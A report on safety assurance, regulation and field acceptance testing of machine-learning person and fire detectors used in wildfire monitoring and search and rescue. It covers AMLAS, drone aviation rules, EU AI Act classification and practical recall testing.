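*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) sets out AMLAS again with the same six stages. Developers and researchers have also applied the method to emergency braking for pedestrians, sepsis treatment advice, and prostate cancer diagnosis. Independent researchers wrote the braking case, so it is a better test of whether outsiders can use AMLAS.

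The 2025 paper illustrates AMLAS with a car that must recognise stop signs. The detector must find a sign within 80 m in 95% of frames, produce false detections in fewer than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 m of its true position. Paterson and colleagues then replace these limits with one requirement on the model, a mean average precision of at least 0.90.

This translation loses information that matters for safety, because two detectors that both score 0.90 can miss different numbers of signs at the threshold the car uses. Paterson and colleagues accept that developers must show that the single score satisfies all three original limits, but testing recall, false detections and position directly at a fixed threshold would be simpler.

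Their method for fog is more useful. They suggest gradually adding fog to the test images until the detector no longer meets its requirement, then comparing that amount of fog with what is expected on the road. A wildfire team could do the same with smoke, thin cloud or smaller fires. The team would then know roughly at what point the detector stops working, not only whether it passed on a few images.

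Paterson and colleagues also list problems that AMLAS has not solved. Developers still lack an agreed way to choose precise safety limits for a model or to justify the data they use. AMLAS covers only the learned component, so the satellite, the radio link and the fire service's response need a wider safety case. It also focuses on networks trained on labelled examples, such as the detectors discussed here, and not on general vision-language models.

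The 2025 paper gives more attention to what happens after deployment. One kind of monitoring checks whether the detector still meets its limits, and another checks whether those limits are still right. In the prostate cancer project, clinical use revealed a hazard the designers had not foreseen. The system could correctly identify cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue, so the team had to revise its hazard analysis.

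The wildfire requirements need the same kind of review because FIRMS is changing. NASA planned to stop delivering data from Suomi NPP, one of the three satellites that carry VIIRS, on November 1, 2026 (NASA, *LANCE Learning Resources*). The two satellites that carry MODIS are due to begin shutting down in late 2026 or early 2027 (NASA, *Transition from MODIS to VIIRS*, 2025). That would leave FIRMS with two of its five instruments. NASA has no direct replacement for the morning MODIS pass, though it is considering data from a European satellite, Sentinel-3. If the requirement remains "no worse than FIRMS", a new detector could meet it and still give fire services less warning than they had when Hawkins and colleagues wrote the safety case.

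## What checks must a detector pass before use?

Hawkins and colleagues had to choose their own limits on misses and false alerts for the wildfire satellite, and a rescue team buying a detector faces a similar task. Aviation regulators in Europe and the United States check that a search drone can fly safely, but not that its detector can find people. The European Union's AI law will apply to some detectors from December 2027, but it sets no minimum recall. A team that wants to know how often its detector will miss someone has to run its own test or ask to see the results of someone else's.

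### Aviation rules and the search itself

European rules sort drone flights by risk. An operator needs no permission to fly a light drone within sight, below 120 m and away from crowds. For riskier flights, such as those beyond the pilot's sight, the operator usually carries out a Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) and submits it to the national authority. SORA estimates the danger to people on the ground from the drone's size and speed and the number of people below, and the danger in the air from the chance of meeting another aircraft. Together, these estimates give the flight a level from I to VI. At higher levels, the operator must provide stronger evidence about the drone's design and upkeep, the crew's training, and how the drone will be kept inside its permitted area.

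This calculation does not include recall, so a drone gets the same level whether its detector finds nine people in ten or none. Giacomossi and colleagues added a limit for missed targets to their planned search swarm, which falls at level IV, but their design has no means of identifying a detector that fails in flight. Each drone reports to the others only whether its navigation, propulsion and communications are working. A drone with mud on its lens would report all three as normal and keep its part of the search area.

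Many rescue flights fall outside the European rules because the EU's basic aviation law exempts search and rescue, police and firefighting flights that a public authority carries out or controls. Each country must still give due regard to safety in these flights and may choose to apply the EU rules to them.

In the United States, a team can fly small drones under Part 107 of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rules. The pilot needs a certificate and must normally keep the drone in sight and below 400 feet. At night the drone must carry a light that other pilots can see from three miles away. The rules don't require anyone to show that the drone's detector works in the dark. Public agencies can also fly their drones as government aircraft with the FAA's authorisation, which also concerns flight safety.

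Research on automating these approvals has the same focus. *A Family-Based Approach to Safety Cases for Controlled Airspaces* (Hunter, Gohar and colleagues, 2025) proposes software that would assemble a safety case for each drone that needs approval to enter controlled airspace. The software would record whether the flight was for recreation, delivery or search and rescue. But the hazards in the paper's example are rain, poor visibility, extreme temperatures, gusts and a low battery, all of which could make the drone crash or hit another aircraft.

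One of their rules would suit a detector, though. If nobody specifies whether a drone can fly in rain, the software treats it as able to fly only in dry weather. A rescue team could likewise assume that a detector does not work in conditions where nobody has tested it.

In a 2024 concept paper, EASA also gave guidance on machine-learning systems that assist people or share tasks with them. The agency asks developers to define the conditions of use, justify their training data and test the finished network against its requirements. In November 2025, it proposed more formal specifications based on this work.

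Whether that guidance would apply to a person detector probably depends on how the detector is used. If a drone uses it to check that an emergency landing spot is empty, a miss could injure a bystander, so the detector affects flight safety. A miss by the same detector during a search for a missing hiker would not make the flight less safe.

### When the EU's AI Act treats a detector as high-risk

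The EU's AI Act places extensive duties on the makers and users of high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways a system can qualify as high-risk. It can be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if an outside body must assess the product. Or its use can be listed in Annex III of the Act, where point 5(d) covers systems that evaluate emergency calls, dispatch emergency services or set priorities for dispatching them.

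*Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) states that emergency services may include search and rescue organisations. A picture from a drone or a mountaintop is not an emergency call, so whether a detector is classified as high risk depends on its role in dispatch. The table shows four of the Commission's examples.

| Intended use | Classification in the draft |
|---|---|
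| Predicts how a wildfire will develop, and triggers dispatch or clearly recommends where to send staff | High-risk |
| Gives early signs of a possible disaster, with no link to dispatch | Outside point 5(d) |
| Shows a commander where casualties are, using data from drones and other sensors | Inside point 5(d), but exempt |
| Interprets weather data before a likely fire or flood, to help commanders place crews in advance | Inside point 5(d), but exempt |

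By these examples, software that only marks possible people in drone images is probably not high-risk, and neither is a smoke detector that only warns of a possible fire. The European Commission would classify a system that alerts people to an emergency as high-risk only if its maker specifically intends it to decide when or where to send help. A product would be high-risk if it recommended which crew to send to a plume, or ranked its marks in the order teams should visit them. It would still be high-risk if a person made the final decision, because the wildfire system in the first row is high-risk even though staff make the decisions.

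A fire camera alert is harder to classify. It gives a dispatch centre the position of a suspected fire so that a crew can get there sooner. The maker could argue that the software only passes on information, but a regulator could reply that an alert with a location is effectively a recommendation. The exemption for casualty maps does not fit well either, because it covers systems that present existing facts without evaluating them, whereas a detection box with a score of 0.6 is the network's estimate and may be wrong.

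The focus on dispatch also leaves out what may be the most dangerous use of a detector, which is ruling out an area. If a coordinator closes a valley because the detector marked nobody there, teams will not search it. But the law may not treat the software as high-risk, since its maker never intended it to dispatch anyone. That could change if the software fed its empty results into a probability map and proposed the next area to search, because it would then be setting priorities for the teams.

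All these readings are provisional. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the guidelines are not binding, though national authorities are expected to follow them, and that only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. The Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded.

A high-risk classification would require the maker to test the system before selling it, using measures and thresholds chosen in advance. The maker would also have to state the system's accuracy in the instructions, build in logging and make human oversight possible. However, the Act does not specify how many people or fires a detector may miss, so a maker could declare a recall of 60% in daylight and still comply if that level was appropriate for the stated purpose.

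### When the EU rules start to apply

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, postponed these duties. For uses on the Annex III list, they now begin on December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026. For AI in regulated products, they begin on August 2, 2028.

If a maker lawfully sells one unit of a model before the deadline, it can keep selling that model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. But the Act as passed in 2024 required older systems intended for public authorities, which would include most fire agencies, to comply by August 2, 2030.

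A significant change to the design ends this grace period. That gives makers a reason to put off improvements, since a better detector could have to meet the full requirements. It is unclear whether retraining a network on new images would count as a significant change.

For a detector built into a drone as a safety component, the requirements would come through aviation law. Most of the AI Act does not apply directly to such products, but the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules. The European Union's new definition of a safety component includes parts intended to reduce risks to people's health and safety, which could describe a detector used to find missing people, but the part must serve a safety function for the product itself or endanger people or property if it fails. It is doubtful that a person detector qualifies, because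 the drone still flies normally when the detector misses a hiker.

Makers also lack most of the technical standards that explain how to comply. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, which covers how AI companies manage quality. Such a standard can require a company to follow a test procedure, but a rescue team would still need to know what recall a detector should reach to pass.

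### What US federal agencies have to do

In April 2025, the White House budget office told federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its likely effects, train its operators and keep monitoring it. Under the memorandum, M-25-21, AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. This could include a detector the Coast Guard uses to direct a search or the Forest Service uses to send out crews. The memorandum does not bind states, counties or volunteer teams, which do much of the country's rescue and firefighting work.

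### Fire detectors in buildings and on hilltops

Fire alarms in buildings are one example of equipment that can face compulsory checks. NFPA 72, the American fire alarm code, has legal force where a state or city adopts it. It allows video detectors for smoke and flames only if a testing organisation has listed the whole system, including its software, for that purpose. The code also requires protection against unauthorised changes to the software, and a new test after any change to the software or its settings. An ISO technical specification from 2017 describes tests for video fire detectors in and around buildings.

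Such tests do not transfer directly to a mountaintop camera. Testers can light a fire of known size in a laboratory room and time the alarm. Outdoors, the same smoke might be 2 km or 30 km away, against dark forest or white cloud. A comparable test for a wildland camera would have to state the height of the smoke column, the distance, the background, the longest acceptable delay and the maximum number of false alarms per camera per day. The rule about software changes, however, would work just as well outdoors.

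*CHAAIS* (Gladkova, Gandikota and colleagues, 2023) sets out a voluntary framework for wildfire AI more generally, from the research organisation MITRE and the US Forest Service. Under the framework, developers study how fire staff work before choosing a task for the AI. They then list what could go wrong, change the design to reduce those risks and measure the result.

The team interviewed 12 people and tried the framework on software that maps vegetation in California's Angeles National Forest. Planners there needed to see details as small as 3 to 5 m across, but their existing images had a resolution of 30 m or worse. They also needed results that would open in the programs they already used. An agency would benefit from identifying such needs before it buys a detector. The case study concerned vegetation maps, though, so it offers no guidance on how many fires a camera can acceptably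 miss.

### What rescue standards measure

Rescue standards cover pilots and cameras more than detectors. NIST, the US measurement institute, has designed test courses in which a pilot flies around buckets and reads small symbols inside them. The score measures how well the pilot, drone and camera work together, so a team could use it to reject a camera whose images are too blurred. It does not measure whether software would mark a person in the picture. NFPA 2400, a standard for public safety drones, mainly covers running a drone programme, training crews and maintaining the aircraft.

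Search theory provides a more suitable test. Researchers measure a searcher's sweep width by scattering objects in places unknown to the searcher and recording which ones the searcher finds. A team can test a detector the same way. If the drone photographs a strip 156 m wide and the detector marks 60% of the people hidden across it, the sweep width is about 94 m. Coordinators could use that figure directly in Koopman's formula. The international manual for air and sea rescue already has tables of sweep widths for human lookouts, and a detector's maker could publish a similar table.

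### Testing a detector on local ground

An acceptance test decides whether a product is good enough for the buyer's own work. Before the first flight, the team should write down the software version, threshold, image size, flying height and pass mark, and change none of them until the test is over. Murphy and Manzini's advice on taking pictures is a sensible basis for the flight plan if the detector was trained on views from straight above. But a team that tilts its camera on real searches should tilt it in the test too.

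Someone who will not operate the detector then picks hiding places at random and records their positions. The choice should be random because organisers may otherwise favour spots that are easy to reach, which are often also easy to see from the air. The volunteers should wear ordinary outdoor clothes, and some should lie curled up or half covered. Dummies are cheaper and can stay out all day, but unheated ones are useless for testing a thermal camera. The operator should not know how many people are hidden. Some flights should pass over ground with nobody hidden, because every mark from those flights is a false alarm.

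The team counts each person once per flight and calculates two figures. The first is the share of all hidden people that the detector marked, which estimates the probability of detection before a reviewer rejects any correct marks. The second is the detector's recall, the share it marked of the people who appear in the pictures. Somebody can use the recorded positions to check afterwards who appears. If the first figure is low and the second is high, the trees are hiding people from the camera, and buying another detector will not help.

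Suppose a team wants a probability of detection of at least 90% over open ground, and gets these results:

| Condition | People hidden | People marked | Share marked | Range compatible with the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open ground, midday | 61 | 59 | 97% | At least 90% |
| Woodland, midday | 61 | 30 | 49% | At least 38% |
| Open ground, late dusk | 10 | 0 | 0% | At most 26% |

The last column uses 95% confidence and assumes that the results are independent. The team can accept the detector for open ground at midday and give woodland flights a much lower probability of detection. It should not use the detector at late dusk, when the detector missed all ten people. Ten people were enough to support this decision, because a detector that found more than 26% of people at late dusk would rarely miss all ten. The combined result, 67%, does not describe any of the three conditions.

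Few teams can recruit 61 volunteers. Moving ten people to new places and changing their poses and clothes is a reasonable substitute, although it gives somewhat less evidence than 61 different people would.

### Five things to report

In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani recommend that any report on a rescue detector include five items, and suggest that agencies make them a condition of purchase.

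| What to report | What it tells the buyer |
|---|---|
| Recall in each condition, at the threshold the team will use | Where the detector fails |
| A score that does not depend on the threshold, such as average precision | Whether a different threshold might help |
| For blur and rain, the image size and the usual size of a person in pixels | Whether the result is likely to apply to the team's own camera |
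| Precision in each condition | Where false alarms increase |
| The effect of any fix on all conditions and on real images | Whether the fix does harm elsewhere |

Their results show why the second item is useful. After they retrained YOLOv11 on darkened SARD images, its recall at the darkest level was 19%, but its average precision was 37%. Average precision cannot exceed the highest recall a detector reaches at any threshold, so a lower threshold would have found at least 37% of the people, though with more false alarms.

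A buyer should also ask how the maker chose the threshold. Vinaykumar and Kamasani chose theirs to maximise F1, a score that gives equal weight to precision and recall. This allows a fair comparison between detectors, but a rescue team may accept many more false alarms to avoid missing someone. Their thresholds on HERIDAL were 0.99 for Faster R-CNN, 0.65 for RT-DETR and 0.45 for YOLOv11, so a team that switches detectors cannot keep its old setting.

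Results from different makers are comparable only if they were scored by the same rules. The *AegisBench* software is free, accepts other detectors and runs on a graphics card with 8 GB of memory. A team could use it to rule out weak detectors before paying for test flights. A detector that passes would still need those flights, because the software tests simulated conditions.

### Who publishes such tests

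The 2010 fire camera trial near Tumut in Australia and the SAVIOUR experiment in Norway are useful templates, because their published results give both the number of targets present and the number found. CAL FIRE's totals and the announcements of the newer Australian camera trials do not include recall, the share of targets present that were found. A rescue service could repeat SAVIOUR with a detector screening the pictures and compare its results with the crews'.

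### Checking the light

A detector that passed its test at midday may stop working during an evening flight. At middle latitudes, daylight fades by a factor of about 100 in the half hour after sunset. At that rate, it would fall to the darkest level in *AegisBench*, about 1/22 of the original light, in about 20 minutes, and many drone flights last longer than that.

A light sensor on the drone can trigger a warning when it gets too dark for the detector, but the team has to set the light level. The team could fly the drone over the same hidden people every ten minutes as evening falls, and note the light level at which the detector drops below its pass mark. The warning should come at a slightly brighter level than that. The team would need to repeat the test for each camera, because sensors and exposure settings differ. Paterson and colleagues suggest a similar test for fog.

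### Testing again after every update

An update can make a detector worse in ways that its overall score doesn't show. When Vinaykumar and Kamasani retrained RT-DETR to work better in darkness, its recall fell by more than three points in 17 of the 24 conditions unrelated to low light. YOLOv11's recall fell by that much in eight of those conditions, and Faster R-CNN's in none.

Even retraining a network on the same images can change how many people it finds. Vinaykumar and Kamasani trained YOLOv11 three times on the same SARD images, changing only the random numbers used in training. On mildly darkened images, the three versions found 18%, 20% and 23% of the people. A retrained network is therefore a new detector, even if its maker used the same images and training method.

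Repeating the whole field test after each update would be expensive. Instead, a team can save the pictures from its first test and run the old and new versions of the detector on them, as long as the maker never trains on those pictures. Suppose the new version finds 12 people that the old one missed, but misses three that the old one found. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen only about 4% of the time, so the update is probably an improvement overall. But if the three people it missed were all lying under trees, the team may prefer to keep the old version for woodland. A short field test is still worthwhile, because the team can't use saved pictures to find problems with a new camera or a change in how the drone takes pictures.

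### Recording misses once the detector is in use

Each search can add evidence about the detector's reliability if the team saves the original pictures, the software version, the threshold, the light level and every mark from each flight, including marks the reviewer rejected. If the missing person later turns out to be visible in a picture, the team can use these records to tell whether the detector failed to mark the person or a reviewer dismissed the mark, and only the first error counts against the detector's recall.

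The team should decide beforehand how many misses will lead it to withdraw the detector. A detector that passed its test with a recall of 90% should miss about two of the next 20 cases in which the person was visible in the pictures. If its recall were still 90%, it would have only a 4% chance of missing five or more, so a fifth miss would be a good reason to stop using the detector and test it again.

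A fire agency can collect this evidence faster because it has more fires, so it could check for missed ones every week.

EU law will require some of this for high-risk systems. Makers will have to monitor their products after sale and report serious incidents, which can include a death to which a malfunction contributed. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, by September 2, 2027. But a maker can report a silent miss only if someone discovers it, usually because a rescue team kept the images and reviewed them.

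Even careful records will probably overstate recall. A team can check its pictures only if someone finds the person, and people the detector misses are less likely to be found. Suppose 100 missing people are visible in the pictures and the detector marks 70 of them, all of whom are rescued. If ground teams later find 15 of the other 30, the records will show 70 marked out of 85, or 82%, when the true recall is 70%. Regular tests with hidden volunteers avoid this error, because the team knows where everyone is.
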